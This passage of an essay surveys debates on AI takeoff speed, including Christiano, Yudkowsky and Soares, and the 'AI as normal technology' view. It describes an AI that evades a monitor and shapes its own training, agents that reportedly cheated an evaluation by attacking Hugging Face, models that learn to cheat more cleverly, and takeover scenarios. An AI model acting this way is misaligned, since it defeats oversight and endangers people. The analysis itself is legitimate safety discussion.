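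Yudkowsky and Soares don't claim to know where the threshold for AI is. They say a model three or four times larger might be enough, or it might take a new architecture and a decade of research. The first possibility is less alarming than it sounds because, by their figures, which include an unofficial estimate for GPT-4, OpenAI's models grew about a thousandfold in four years. Developers had therefore already made several increases of that size without a jump like the human one.

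Christiano replies that evolution was hardly selecting chimpanzees for the ability to design technology, do science or build up culture, because these abilities contribute very little to a chimpanzee's success. Simple changes that would have made chimpanzees much better at them could therefore go unused for a long time. Evolution doesn't select for a trait because it will help distant descendants, and it acts mostly on individuals, who gain little from passing on knowledge that benefits the whole group. When conditions changed and these abilities became an advantage, they improved quickly.

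AI developers, by contrast, want useful systems all along. Astral Codex Ten compares evolution to a company that makes better and better products but forgot to set up a sales department. When it finally sets one up, sales go from almost nothing to millions overnight. A company that cares about profit would have taken such an easy gain much sooner, and Christiano expects AI companies to do the same. He concludes that AI's usefulness is much more likely to improve steadily than primates' usefulness was.

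Yudkowsky thought this explanation was insufficient. Whatever evolution was selecting for, it produced humans by adding relatively few genes to something like a chimpanzee, and humans could handle a huge range of new problems. So at least one small change in a mind's design can make it much more general, and AI developers might find another. He granted that AI progress should look at least somewhat different when people are aiming for generality, but said Christiano had given no reason to expect it to be smooth.

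### Ngo's criticism of Christiano's reply

According to Issa Rice's wiki, Christiano's reply dates from 2018, and its usual name, the "changing selection pressures argument", comes from *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, a 2020 post by the AI researcher Richard Ngo. Ngo points out that the reply is right only if simple changes would have made chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture, and if human developers keep pursuing all the simple, powerful changes to their AIs. He gave these two claims probabilities of 50% and 30%, but warned that both were hard to define. If they are independent, his estimates give the reply a 15% chance of being right.

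Ngo then considers why other species have so little culture. Christiano thinks evolution failed to select for it, because language is no use to the first animal that speaks if no others listen. Ngo gives this explanation a 45% probability, though many animals have evolved altruistic behaviour despite similar obstacles, perhaps because it began among relatives. He gives 15% to the possibility that cultural skills are too complex for animals without strong general abilities.

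The remaining 40% went to the possibility that culture isn't very useful until an animal has other skills. Suppose each learner copies a technique correctly with probability *p*. A chain of learners then has an expected length of roughly 1/(1 − *p*), which is 10 when *p* is 90% and 20 when *p* is 95%. That small improvement in copying doubles how long a technique survives, giving later generations twice as long to build on it. If AI has skills like this, its usefulness could jump even though its developers had been trying to make it useful from the start.

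Developers can also overlook valuable ideas. AI researchers neglected neural networks for years after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert criticised them in their book *Perceptrons*. Ngo doubts that anyone who had never seen cultural learning would have predicted that it would be hugely valuable to chimpanzees.

Modern AI makes such oversights more likely, in his view, because people design the training process but not the details of the network it produces. They may not understand a network well enough to notice what it lacks. Or they may know what they want but be unable to measure it, so they train on tasks that are easy to score and hope that the skills carry over. Their training would then resemble evolution in a way that Christiano said it didn't. An overlooked idea could also have a bigger effect the longer it went unnoticed, if it let researchers make better use of computing power that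 had become cheap in the meantime.

Writing the post moved Ngo only slightly towards expecting a very fast takeoff, and he noted that even Christiano's gradual takeoff is much faster than most people expect. In *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty*, from 2021, he added in Christiano's favour that chimpanzees evolved without a culture that could accumulate, whereas developers train AIs on human language and knowledge from the beginning. Later systems therefore can't make large gains by acquiring culture for the first time.

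Vinding (2020) makes a related but stronger objection in *Chimps, Humans, and AI*. Humans have symbolic language and technology that builds on earlier technology, and chimpanzees have essentially neither. Vinding describes this as a change from zero to one, which can happen only once. Quintin Pope's *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023) also rejects the inference from human evolution to a sudden leap in AI.

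Yudkowsky and Soares partly agree. They say language and science may not be thresholds for machines that had some of both from the start, but suggest that something else might be, such as better long-term memory or the ability to keep learning. That is possible, but the human case would then provide very little evidence about when a jump would happen or how large it would be. The chimpanzee comparison is good evidence that intelligence can have thresholds, but weak evidence that AI is about to cross one. Astral Codex Ten also concluded from the dispute that the comparison shouldn't carry much weight.

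### What a lead would be worth

There is no obvious reason why the human brain should be the best possible thinking machine, and few critics say it is. They more often doubt that extra intelligence would achieve anything extraordinary. The post *Intelligence Is Not Magic, But Your Threshold For “Magic” Is Pretty Low* answers them with the example of Trevor Rainbolt, who can correctly guess that a photograph of nothing but blue sky was taken in Indonesia. Most people would have called this impossible, which shows that they are poor judges of what can be inferred from a little data. However, guessing where a photograph was taken is very different from taking over a country.

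*AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* describes Bostrom's account, in which an AI would gain a decisive strategic advantage through "cognitive superpowers". One of these is doing its own research on how to build a better AI, which would let it keep extending its lead.

A decisive military lead needn't look godlike. *The Free World Must Prevail*, an essay in *Situational Awareness*, cites the 1991 Gulf War, in which the American-led coalition lost 31 tanks and destroyed more than 3,000 Iraqi ones. The coalition had better sensors, guided weapons and early stealth aircraft, all of which Iraqi engineers could have understood. The essay suggests that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive. However, the coalition already had its tanks and aircraft when the war began, while a newly superintelligent program would have to acquire the equivalent or persuade people to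 supply it.

*Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* considers whether the country that leads in AI could become dominant through economic growth alone, without war. Either route depends on rivals failing to catch up. A RAND study sets out the opposing view that competitors will invest and imitate, so an early lead in human-level AI will shrink, and the main uncertainty is how long that takes. A lead of a few months would matter little if progress were slow, but it might be enough in a fast takeoff, where the leader goes from human level to superintelligence within those months.

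Yudkowsky and Soares also don't think that fast thought translates directly into fast technology. In *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?* they describe a three-hour shopping trip, with two hours spent on horseback. A car ten times as fast as the horse cuts the travelling to 12 minutes, but the shopper still spends an hour in the store, so the whole trip is only 2.5 times as fast. They argue that an AI would also shorten the time spent on experiments, the equivalent of the hour in the store, by finding quicker tests, running many at once or working out the answer from old data. How much time it could save depends on physics and laboratories as well as intelligence.

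### The story of Sable

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* has a narrower thesis than its title. As Zvi Mowshowitz's *Book Review* states it, everyone dies if anyone builds superintelligence under anything like present conditions, using anything close to current techniques. Mowshowitz agrees, except that he would say everyone "probably" dies.

The middle part of the book is a story about how it could happen. A company called Galvanic has built an AI called Sable. Sable becomes smarter when it runs on more machines at once, which the book calls "parallel scaling". Galvanic tests this by having Sable work on hard mathematical problems using all the company's processors. A smaller AI watches for any sign that Sable is planning to improve itself, but Sable drifts into a way of thinking that the monitor doesn't recognise. Sable then influences its own training so that the weaker version sold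 to the public will carry on its plans.

Copies of the public version find each other online. They steal Sable's code, pay for computers with stolen cryptocurrency and recruit people, including some who believe that Sable is their boyfriend. Sable releases a virus that feels like a mild cold and, a month later, gives its victims an average of twelve kinds of cancer. Desperate for cures, people give Sable enormous computing power and let AI do the work of the sick. Sable becomes fully superintelligent only near the end. By then it has enough robots or nanotechnology to manage without people, and humanity dies.

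Sable isn't very powerful for most of the story. It steals, lies and depends on people to keep the electricity on. *Why is Galvanic depicted as being insufficiently careful?* says in a note that the story keeps Sable relatively unintelligent for as long as possible. The virus is far beyond anything a terrorist could make today, but nothing in the plot requires omniscience or breaking the laws of physics.

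Reviewers objected more to how Yudkowsky and Soares arranged the plot. In his *Book Review*, Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten calls parallel scaling a "deus ex machina". He writes that it turns a world of many competing, gradually improving AIs into one where a single AI suddenly goes from safe to dangerous. He says that if Yudkowsky and Soares think such a technique is likely, they should have defended that view, since it is their real disagreement with more moderate people, and that otherwise they shouldn't have used the technique.

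Other reviewers were less sympathetic. The Spectator's *The end is nigh* called the book's argument urgent but not well developed, and described its story as near-future science fiction. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* objected that the book supports an extraordinary claim with thought experiments and unexamined premises instead of extraordinary evidence. Asterisk's *More Was Possible* criticised the book's handling of details, but noted that AI safety advocates still widely agree that a superintelligence could take over the world and would be inclined to.

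Alexander preferred *AI 2027*, a scenario he helped write, which a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. In it, a fictional American company uses its AI agents to speed up its research, and during 2027 the agents take over most of the work. Their goals drift during ordinary training and testing, away from what the company intended. The company releases them for the usual commercial reasons, and people gradually give them control of the economy because it is profitable. The group has since revised its forecast dates.

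*AI 2027* accepts most of the premises of the sudden-jump argument, including automated research that compounds and a leader that ends up with overwhelming power. However, its takeoff is gradual rather than overnight. It lasts only a year or two, but researchers get some time to examine the early signs of danger. Alexander suspects that Yudkowsky and Soares found the scenario too moderate.

The video channel AI in Context retells Sable's story without parallel scaling or humanlike long-term memory, on the grounds that more capable versions of existing technology might be dangerous enough. This answers the complaint that the plot needs a breakthrough, but it also makes the sudden jump less necessary.

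### Whether the route matters

Yudkowsky and Soares say in *Resources for Part II* that their story about Sable isn't a prediction. In *Why did you have Sable’s expansion phase go that way?*, they say they chose an especially slow and comprehensible version, and could have had Galvanic simply tell Sable to improve itself as much as possible. They write in *Why did you pick this setup?* that any detailed story contains implausible steps, but that Sable has many options and all of them lead to the same outcome. They invite unpersuaded readers to write an equally detailed story of their own, and say that hopeful stories tend to make the AI unrealistically easy to align or unrealistically weak.

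This is a good answer to someone who doubts the virus or the stolen cryptocurrency. If an AI has twenty routes to power, showing that one is far-fetched doesn't make people much safer. But the answer works only if the routes don't all depend on the same doubtful step. In nearly every version, some AI has to become much more capable than its overseers and rivals before anyone stops it. If that step is unlikely, so is every route that depends on it, however many there are.

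The authors don't think that step has to happen quickly. They consider a fast takeoff "decently likely", but their conclusion requires only that AIs keep getting better at predicting and steering the world until they surpass humans. Speed matters to them mainly because a fast takeoff would leave less time to act. So evidence against a sudden jump wouldn't refute the book, and a reader can accept its conclusion without expecting one.

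A slower approach to superintelligence could still change the outcome if people used the time well. *I enjoyed most of IABIED* agrees with much of Yudkowsky and Soares's book but expects many opportunities to reduce the risk along the way, and favors putting most of the effort into using them. Yudkowsky and Soares expect people to waste those opportunities, which is a claim more about companies and governments than about the speed of AI.

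## The case for incremental development

People who doubt the sudden jump disagree about most of what a risk analyst needs to know, though writers often lump them together. Some expect AI to become overwhelmingly powerful, perhaps within a few years, through a series of systems that are each a little better than the last. Others expect lasting limits on how fast AI can change the world, however good the models get. Christiano is the best-known member of the first group. The second has formed around an essay by Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor.

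### Why a worse version should come first

Christiano argued in a February 2018 essay that a bad version of something is easier to build than a good one, so before anyone can build an AI capable of taking over the world, somebody will be able to build one that is slightly worse. The slightly worse AI would have almost as much effect, so it would be worth a lot of money, and people would build it, sell it and put it to work. By the time the strongest system existed, weaker ones would already have transformed the economy and the armed forces, and the new system would have to compete with machines nearly as capable.

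He also made the argument in terms of investment. Suppose somebody can raise a certain sum to train an AI that could take over the world. Six months earlier, it was almost certainly worth raising half as much to train one that could merely transform the world, since the owner would collect six months of enormous profits. The same reasoning applies to weapons, since a rival who spent less, but sooner, would have a large military advantage and could use it to take what the would-be leader owned.

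Christiano thought this reasoning had a great track record, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception. He said he would be persuaded that AI was another exception if the arguments for expecting a jump were anywhere near as strong as they were for nuclear weapons, but he hadn't found any that were.

Much of the essay answers those arguments by supplying the intermediate case that each one leaves out. Between today's AI, which is slow to deploy, and a very powerful AI, which would be fast to deploy, there will be AI that takes an intermediate time. Before an AI is great at improving itself, another will be mediocre at it. If generality is extremely useful, designers will put up with slow or expensive systems to get it early, so the first general systems will be weak. Removing the last human from a process won't suddenly make it much faster either. By the time the chemistry company stops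 asking chemists to approve its agent's orders, the chemists will probably be adding little to the agent's work.

These replies show that intermediate stages exist, but not how long they last. Yudkowsky complained in 2021 that Christiano kept treating "before" as "five years before" when it could mean five days. A mediocre self-improving AI might precede a great one by a month or an hour.

Christiano answered by extrapolating from the rate of progress at the point when AI matches people. He expected AI's output in any given field to rise gradually, match human output and then pass it. If AI near that point takes about a year to become twice as useful, takeoff should take months or years, because there is no reason for progress to speed up abruptly just then. He asked why AI would overtake human researchers only once it could double its abilities in ten seconds, when it should overtake them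 as soon as it was as fast as they were.

The doublings could still come quickly after that. Christiano imagined AI making the whole field of AI research twice as fast, then twice as fast again after another six months, and again after three. If each doubling took half as long as the one before, the series 6 + 3 + 1.5 + ... would add up to 12 months, and a gradual process would pass every level of ability within a year. A shortage of chips would end the series long before that, but the sum shows that gradual development can still be fast.

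Christiano's argument also depends on people using the weaker systems. He told Yudkowsky that a sudden takeoff was very likely if people refused to use AI to speed up AI research, or couldn't for some reason unrelated to its abilities, and then one day became willing. A long ban on automated research could therefore lead to the sudden takeoff it was meant to prevent, once the ban was lifted.

Yudkowsky's favourite counterexample was AlphaGo, a DeepMind program that broke the trend in computer Go with few technical novelties. Christiano replied that it is easier to improve something people haven't spent much on. In 2021 he guessed that the world was spending around $10 billion a year on AI research and $100 billion on hardware research, and he expected the total to reach trillions before takeoff. An industry of that size is much harder to surprise than a few Go programmers. This is a good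 reason to expect fewer jumps from clever engineering, but a jump could still come from a new idea, which money can't reliably buy.

### Measuring takeoff by world output

To make the disagreement testable, Christiano proposed calling a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it doubles over any one-year interval. AI Impacts considered the general version, in which every doubling in *n* years comes after a complete doubling that took 4*n* years or less.

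An economy must grow about 19% a year to double in four years, and 100% to double in one. At 3% a year, the world economy takes about 23 years to double. So Christiano was predicting several years of growth without modern precedent before the year in which output doubled. He expected AI that could produce 50% growth to come years before AI that could produce 100% growth. He chose output as the measure because he thought it a good indicator of AI's other effects, including large military advantages. In the later debate, he put the probability of a gradual takeoff by this test at 70% and of a sudden one at 30%.

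Yudkowsky thought the test required an oddly specific kind of AI. It would have to be general enough to double the world economy in four years, but during that time nobody could use it, or anything built alongside it, to make an AI that would end the world. Regulators would also have to allow it, and he expected AIs that build houses to be illegal. He was willing to count an AI consuming the solar system over a few days as the first one-year doubling, and to argue that no four-year doubling would come before it.

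Yudkowsky argued that precursors can have little effect, pointing out that nobody launched a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin that had 95% of its ideas and handled 10% as many transactions. However, Bitcoin is a single product, and Christiano's argument is about a whole industry, which can earn a lot from worse products even if most individual predecessors fail. Yudkowsky granted that somebody might make good money from superhuman translation for six months, but he didn't think it would change the eventual outcome.

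World output hasn't yet doubled over any four-year interval, so by Christiano's definition the takeoff hasn't started, and we can't yet use his test to determine who was right. We may never learn much about AI's abilities from it. The economists Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, agree with technologists that an explosion in AI capabilities is already happening. They still consider growth above 10% extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years, and suggest 4% to 5% as a more reasonable baseline. At 5%, output takes about 14 years to double. If they are right, AI could become far more capable than people while the economy grew much more slowly than Christiano's test requires.

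### Progress inside one company

Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the work on *AI 2027*, objected to using output at all. He argued that AI could, and probably would, bring the world to a point of no return before economic growth accelerated. One discussion of his argument added that a big new technology may at first reduce measured output because people put their effort into adopting it.

An AI company can let its own researchers use a model as soon as it finishes training, without waiting for customers to reorganise their work or for regulators to approve anything. Suppose the supplier of the chemistry company's agent keeps its best models in-house for a year and uses them to develop better ones. The supplier's staff see a series of small improvements, while the chemists go on using last year's agent and the national accounts show some extra spending on chips and electricity. When the supplier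 releases its latest model, the chemists see the kind of jump that Christiano's argument was supposed to rule out.

Christiano could reply that holding back a good product is expensive and that a competitor would sell one. This reply is less convincing once the models are worth more as researchers than as products. But he expected signs of takeoff only in parts of the economy. In 2021 he thought steel production might even fall as manufacturers shifted capacity to computers. He predicted soaring prices for chip-making inputs, extraordinary valuations for AI companies and hundreds of billions of dollars spent on automating AI research.

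Investment and the speed of research are therefore better early warning signs than GDP. But the best evidence about research speed belongs to the companies. Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) reports that Christiano complained about this in November 2026, when researchers from the evaluation group METR had spent weeks looking at private data at Anthropic that they couldn't publish.

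### Many systems instead of one

Hanson reached a similar conclusion from the history of innovation. In his view, most progress comes from many small improvements scattered across firms that copy and trade with one another, so a single small project is very unlikely to outgrow everyone else. But he has also argued, by extrapolating from the transitions to farming and industry, that after the next transition the world economy could double in between a week and a month. He disagrees with Yudkowsky mainly about how many participants would share in the growth.

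Eric Drexler offered a different version in his 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence*, which describes AI as a growing collection of services, each with a bounded job such as translating a document or designing a circuit. Some of these services would help develop new ones, so AI could speed up AI research without anyone building a single agent with its own long-term goals. The chemistry company could buy one service to propose syntheses, another to check them for hazards and a third to place orders.

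In Drexler's picture, the company has more places to inspect the work, but customers may prefer one agent that does everything, since it saves them from passing results between services. That preference could move the market away from the arrangement he hoped for, even though it was technically possible. A collection of services can also act like an agent when somebody connects them in a loop, as in the story about the paperclip program.

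### Christiano's warning of November 2026

Expecting a "slow takeoff" doesn't mean thinking powerful AI is a long way off. *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* warned about this misreading, and Christiano's recent statements should put an end to it.

In November 2026 he gave the Hinton Lectures in Toronto. He leads the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, and had joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation in September, but he was speaking for himself. The transcript in Christiano and Wiblin's *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026) begins with what he called his most important sentence, that there is a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years. He meant that AI systems would pursue goals and control what happens on Earth, and that even Donald Trump would be no more able to stop them than an ordinary person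 would be to stop the US military.

He had no quantitative model behind this, and said any number would be somebody's subjective opinion. He thought the chance of a takeover would be roughly 50% if developers built AI in the quickest and easiest way they could. He hoped the real figure was much lower, because people wouldn't go that fast, but he considered the risk exceptionally high even with realistic policy responses.

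A few days later, in Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), he gave roughly a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers don't slow down. He put the risk of a takeover in that year closer to 10% than to 1%. In September, according to Infobae, he had estimated a 4% chance of a catastrophic loss of control within one year and 15% within three. A takeover and a catastrophic loss of control may not be quite the same event, but he had clearly become more alarmed. His timelines were much longer in Patel's earlier interview, *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover*, where he gave 15% by 2030 and 40% by 2040.

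He had recently given even odds that AI progress would accelerate for a sustained period. He raised this to about two in three after seeing METR's and Anthropic's evidence that progress had sped up, and a burst of AI results in mathematics and computer science. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports his claim that mathematics advanced more in October 2026 than in the previous decade. He asked what would happen if machine learning went the same way. Machine learning research is messier than mathematics and needs more computing power, but AI companies are far more determined to automate it.

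None of this contradicts the main argument of 2018. Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026) points out that, apart from the timing, the world Christiano describes is remarkably close to the one he might have described in 2016. Christiano now thinks AI could make ten years of progress in a single year. Even then, each system could still follow a slightly weaker one.

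The output test is different, because if superintelligence arrives by late 2027, there won't have been time for the economy to double over four years beforehand. Christiano's definition could still be met if superintelligence then took several years to make the economy double in a single year, as the economists' delays suggest it might. Otherwise, his own one-in-three estimate implies a substantial chance that the result will favor Yudkowsky. He anticipated something like this in 2021, when he told Yudkowsky that his prediction would be wrong if AI was building a Dyson sphere, a structure that captures a star's energy, by 2025.

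His account of how a takeover might begin is also closer to the objection about secret progress than to the world of 2018. In the scenario from Patel's interview, as summarised in *Timelines are getting crazy short* (Häggström, 2026), a swarm of agents inside an AI company gains effective control of the company and copies itself out. Billions of copies then take over internet-connected infrastructure and overthrow the US government. The first half of this scenario does not require an economy that AI has already transformed.

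### Planning for the first dangerous system

An analyst who accepts the gradual view should start from the earliest system able to do serious harm. It will arrive before any superintelligence, so people will have to survive it first, and what they learn from it will shape how they handle its successors. It will also arrive when other companies, governments and criminals have systems almost as good.

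For the chemistry company, this means finding the weakest agent that could hurt somebody and asking whether the present safeguards would stop it. Such an agent might be able to forge a chemist's approval for an order, but not to design a new pathogen or break into a bank. The analyst can have another AI of similar ability check orders, which would be pointless against an omniscient agent. But the analyst also has to assume that anyone who wants to steal the company's formulas has an AI of similar ability.

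There may already be a real example of an early dangerous system. During a cybersecurity test at OpenAI in 2026, AI agents cheated to get a good score. They attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, and ended up in control of the computers running their evaluation. Christiano and Wiblin compare the events to a takeover attempt, except that the agents neither saw humans as obstacles nor aimed to take over completely. On a sudden-jump view, such a warning was not guaranteed, so the incident is some evidence for gradualism.

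Developers can get a warning without learning from it. Yudkowsky predicted in 2021 that an AI with a partial grasp of its situation would avoid some of the things its operators would object to, and that they would congratulate themselves on having such a good AI. Christiano now reports an uncomfortably similar result: when developers penalise cheating, the models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly instead of stopping.

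The assumption of near-equals can also mislead an analyst. Two AIs of equal ability check each other only if they fail in different ways. In Christiano's scenario, the billions of systems are copies that work together, so adding more of them increases the danger. The chemistry company would gain little by having a second copy of its agent check the first one's orders, because anything that persuaded the first to order a dangerous reagent might well persuade the second to approve it.

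Gradualists also disagree about how to use the time that a gradual takeoff provides. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* argues that time during takeoff is more valuable than time before it, because that is when people can study the systems that matter. It concludes that the world should be willing to give up time now for time later, and that a slow, continuous takeoff is more likely if it starts soon.

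Christiano agrees that the later period is the valuable one, but in 2026 he drew the opposite conclusion about the present. He wants AI companies to stop making algorithmic progress until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft. If a company pauses because it discovers that a model is dangerous, and a foreign government then steals the model, the company loses the lead that allowed it to wait. On this view, starting early helps only if the companies have first made it possible to stop. This position seems stronger, because the argument for starting early rests on the assumption that somebody will be able to keep the takeoff slow.

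### AI as a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI will transform the world but deny that it will do so quickly. They compare it to electricity and the internet, which they also consider normal technologies despite their large effects. They oppose the tendency they see in both utopian and dystopian writing to treat AI as a separate species, highly autonomous and potentially superintelligent.

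Readers often took the title "AI as Normal Technology" to mean that AI was overrated. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, answer that normal doesn't mean mundane or predictable. They add that anyone who moved towards their view because GPT-5 disappointed them may not have understood it. Their argument is mostly about what happens after someone builds a capable model, so it could still hold even if many impressive models came out.

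The argument rests on a distinction between capability, what an AI can do when given a task, and power, its ability to change its surroundings. This is close to Luuk's separation of intelligence from control. Narayanan and Kapoor also stress that humans owe most of their power to technology, not to their brains alone. The relevant opponent for an advanced AI is therefore a society of people who also have AI tools, not one unaided person.

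Much alignment research aims to ensure that a powerful AI would share people's goals. Narayanan and Kapoor, who distinguish capability from power, would rather keep a capable AI from gaining power, using methods engineers already know, such as giving a program only the permissions its job requires. The extreme baseline assumes that these safeguards have failed completely.

### How a capability spreads

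Their account of speed comes from the study of how innovations spread. Narayanan's slides for a World Bank conference divide the process into stages. Researchers first invent a method, such as the large language model. Developers turn it into a product, such as a code editor with AI built in. Early adopters then use the product, for example to make simple apps. In the last stage, people and organisations adapt how they work to what the technology can do.

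The slides emphasise a big gap between the first two stages. Evaluating a model doesn't show whether a product based on it is useful, partly because a model that can do a task may not do it reliably. A laboratory agent that plans 95 out of 100 syntheses correctly would score very well on a benchmark, but the chemistry company would still have to pay somebody to check all 100, because it wouldn't know which five were wrong.

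Adaptation takes longer still. When factories first replaced steam engines with electric motors, many owners kept the old layout and saw little benefit. The big gains came decades later, after factories had rearranged their machines and retrained their workers. Similarly, the chemistry company may need new contracts, different insurance and a laboratory designed for robots before its agent makes much difference to its profits. Each of these changes involves people outside the AI industry, and better models don't necessarily help those people work faster.

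In Mounk's interview *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan says AI's effects, both good and bad, will take decades, not months or years, because there are so many bottlenecks between its capabilities and those effects. He and Sayash Kapoor had already argued in May 2025 that human-level AI is not a milestone, because no threshold of capability leads to sudden impacts.

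Narayanan and Kapoor have since applied the framework to particular industries. Their index, *At a glance*, lists essays from 2026 arguing that AI won't automatically make legal services cheaper and that it hasn't replaced software engineers and won't. A paper from February tries to measure the gap between capability and reliability. In August they reported early evidence from two case studies that AI agents couldn't yet do open-ended AI research. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam adds figures from inside OpenAI and Google to support the view that benchmarks exaggerate what AI can do in real work.

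The claim about AI research matters most to the disagreement with Christiano, and it is also the claim that new models are most likely to overturn. Two case studies from August can't show what AI agents will be able to do a year later, and they came before the October results that changed Christiano's mind. New models are much less likely to overturn the claims about lawyers and factories, because those depend on human institutions that change slowly however capable the models become.

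### Harm that doesn't wait for adoption

Critics have mostly attacked the word "normal". *AI is Not Normal Technology* argues that Narayanan and Kapoor infer from AI's gradual effects that it is continuous with past technologies, and from this that it is normal. It accepts that the effects may be gradual at first, but denies that this makes AI just another tool. The objection is fair, because AI could spread as gradually as electricity did and still learn to do things electricity never could, such as run a power company.

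theahura (2026), in *AI is not a normal technology*, reduces the whole dispute to whether AI will eventually do everything that a human can do, only better. The post sees no reason why it couldn't, since developers can pay people to record themselves doing any task and train the next model on the recordings. If that is right, AI could also do the work of adoption. An agent could redesign the laboratory, negotiate with the insurer and train the staff, which would remove some of the bottlenecks that kept electric motors from paying off for decades. It couldn't remove all of them, because a regulator may insist on taking six months however good the application is.

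A more damaging criticism is that the theory of diffusion describes how people benefit from a technology, and harm needn't follow the same path. A hospital has to buy an AI product, test it and reorganise its wards before it benefits, while a criminal needs only one capable agent and an unpatched server to hold the hospital to ransom. The hospital's slowness protects it from disruption by its own AI but makes it more vulnerable to attacks that use other people's AI.

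Christiano's scenario needs even less adoption because it begins in the company that built the AI, which has already given its agents computers, credentials and research to do. The agents in the Hugging Face incident also obtained access that nobody had meant to give them, so whether capability becomes power depends on security as well as on the permissions people grant. Narayanan and Kapoor can correctly answer that controlling some servers is far from controlling a country. The argument is then about how an AI would get from one to the other.

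The guide has one section on why it is hard to find a middle ground between its view and that of *AI 2027*, and another on how hard it is to understand one worldview while committed to a different one. An analyst who compromises by expecting half as much disruption in twice the time could end up with a plan that suits neither case.

### Accidents, misuse and resilience

If AI is a normal technology, the baseline for a risk analysis should be the trouble that powerful technologies usually cause. At the chemistry company, this would include an agent that confuses milligrams with grams, a thief with a stolen password and a customer who orders a harmless-looking ingredient for a poison. An analyst can use records of past accidents and thefts to estimate how often such things happen, but nobody could make a similar estimate for an all-knowing adversary.

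Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect the model itself to prevent most misuse. In a 2024 essay they wrote that trying to make an AI model that nobody can misuse is like trying to make a computer that nobody can use for bad things. A model asked for a persuasive email can't determine whether the email is for marketing or fraud, because that depends on what the sender does next. Email filters and banks are better placed to catch the fraud. Likewise, the chemistry company's suppliers and shipping department may be better placed than its agent to notice that a customer is assembling a poison.

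They therefore recommend resilience, meaning that society should be able to absorb harm and recover from it even when nobody predicted how it would happen. The company might keep paper copies of its procedures, make sure the robots stop safely when the network fails and practise running the laboratory by hand. These precautions are cheap, would help in many kinds of emergency and don't require anyone to decide whether superintelligence is a year or a century away.

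Resilience depends on someone being able to recover. Christiano told Patel that if a much more capable model caused an incident like the one at Hugging Face, humanity could find it hard to recover. Mowshowitz thinks many people doubt this and considers it a key point of disagreement. A company that plans only to recover would have no fallback if it couldn't, so the chemists also need to identify which of the agent's possible actions they could never undo and block those in advance.

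## How much any intelligence could know

The extreme baseline assumes total knowledge as well as total power. An omniscient laboratory agent would know the yield of every reaction before anyone ran it, and how each chemist would answer every request. The classic description of such a mind comes from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, who in 1814 imagined an intelligence that knew all the forces of nature and the position of every object at one instant, and could analyse all this data. He wrote that nothing would be uncertain to it, and that it would see the future as plainly as the past.

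No physical mind could know everything, as Laplace's imagined intelligence does. But it matters a lot how far short the best possible mind would fall, because an almost omniscient AI could be as dangerous as an omniscient one.

### Twelve bounces of a pinball

A system is chaotic if small errors in someone's knowledge of it grow exponentially. *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* (Heninger, 2023) calculates how fast such errors grow in a simplified game of pinball. Three discs stand in a triangle on a flat, frictionless table, and a ball bounces between them without losing speed. The player tries to keep the ball between the discs as long as possible.

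Imagine two balls that approach a disc of radius R on parallel paths, a tiny distance *d*₀ apart. Because the disc is curved, they strike it where its surface faces in slightly different directions, and the angle between those directions is at least *d*₀/R. Bouncing doubles the angle, so the balls leave on paths that diverge by at least 2*d*₀/R. They then travel at least a distance L to the next disc, and by that time the gap between them is

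*d*₁ ≥ (2L/R) × *d*₀.

With discs of radius 2 cm standing 5 cm apart, 2L/R equals 5, so the gap grows at least fivefold with each bounce. Suppose the player knows the ball's position to within the width of an atom, about 10⁻¹⁰ m. Twelve bounces multiply this error by at least 5¹², or about 2.4 × 10⁸, to at least 2.4 cm, which is more than the radius of a disc. The player then can't tell whether the ball will hit the next disc or miss it.

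Better instruments extend the forecast only slightly. If the player knows the ball's position to a tenth of a micrometre, the forecast fails at about the eighth bounce. Measuring a thousand times more precisely, down to the width of an atom, adds about four bounces, because an error grows 625-fold over four bounces. Quantum mechanics prevents much further improvement, because fixing the position more precisely than this makes the ball's velocity less certain, and the forecast fails after a similar number of bounces.

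Greater intelligence wouldn't help either. The ball follows simple geometry, and a player with an unlimited computer could do the calculation perfectly, but it would still start from a slightly wrong position for the ball.

However, the number twelve is specific to this table, and errors grow much more slowly in some other systems. According to AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023), the slow churning of rock in the Earth's mantle may also be chaotic, but errors there probably take at least 100,000 years to grow appreciably. Chaos in the mantle therefore wouldn't interfere with a ten-year plan.

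### Weather, brains and manipulation

Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, argue that chaos sets low limits on how good even an unlimited intelligence could be at some skills. Weather is their standard example. Simulations of the atmosphere predict it well for a few days, but after about ten days they do worse than a guess based on past weather at the same place and time of year. Averages are often predictable even when particular events aren't. A forecaster can't know whether it will rain on a given day next June, but can estimate how many wet days the month will have. In some chaotic systems, though, even the averages change unpredictably.

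Brains may be partly chaotic. Single neurons and small networks of neurons behave chaotically in some conditions but not others. Heninger and Johnson say nobody fully knows what this means for a whole brain, but they think some important aspects of human behaviour are probably inherently unpredictable. AI Impacts puts the timescale for chaos among neurons at less than a second. Where behaviour depends on that chaos, even the most accurate copy of a brain that physics allows would stop matching the original within about a second.

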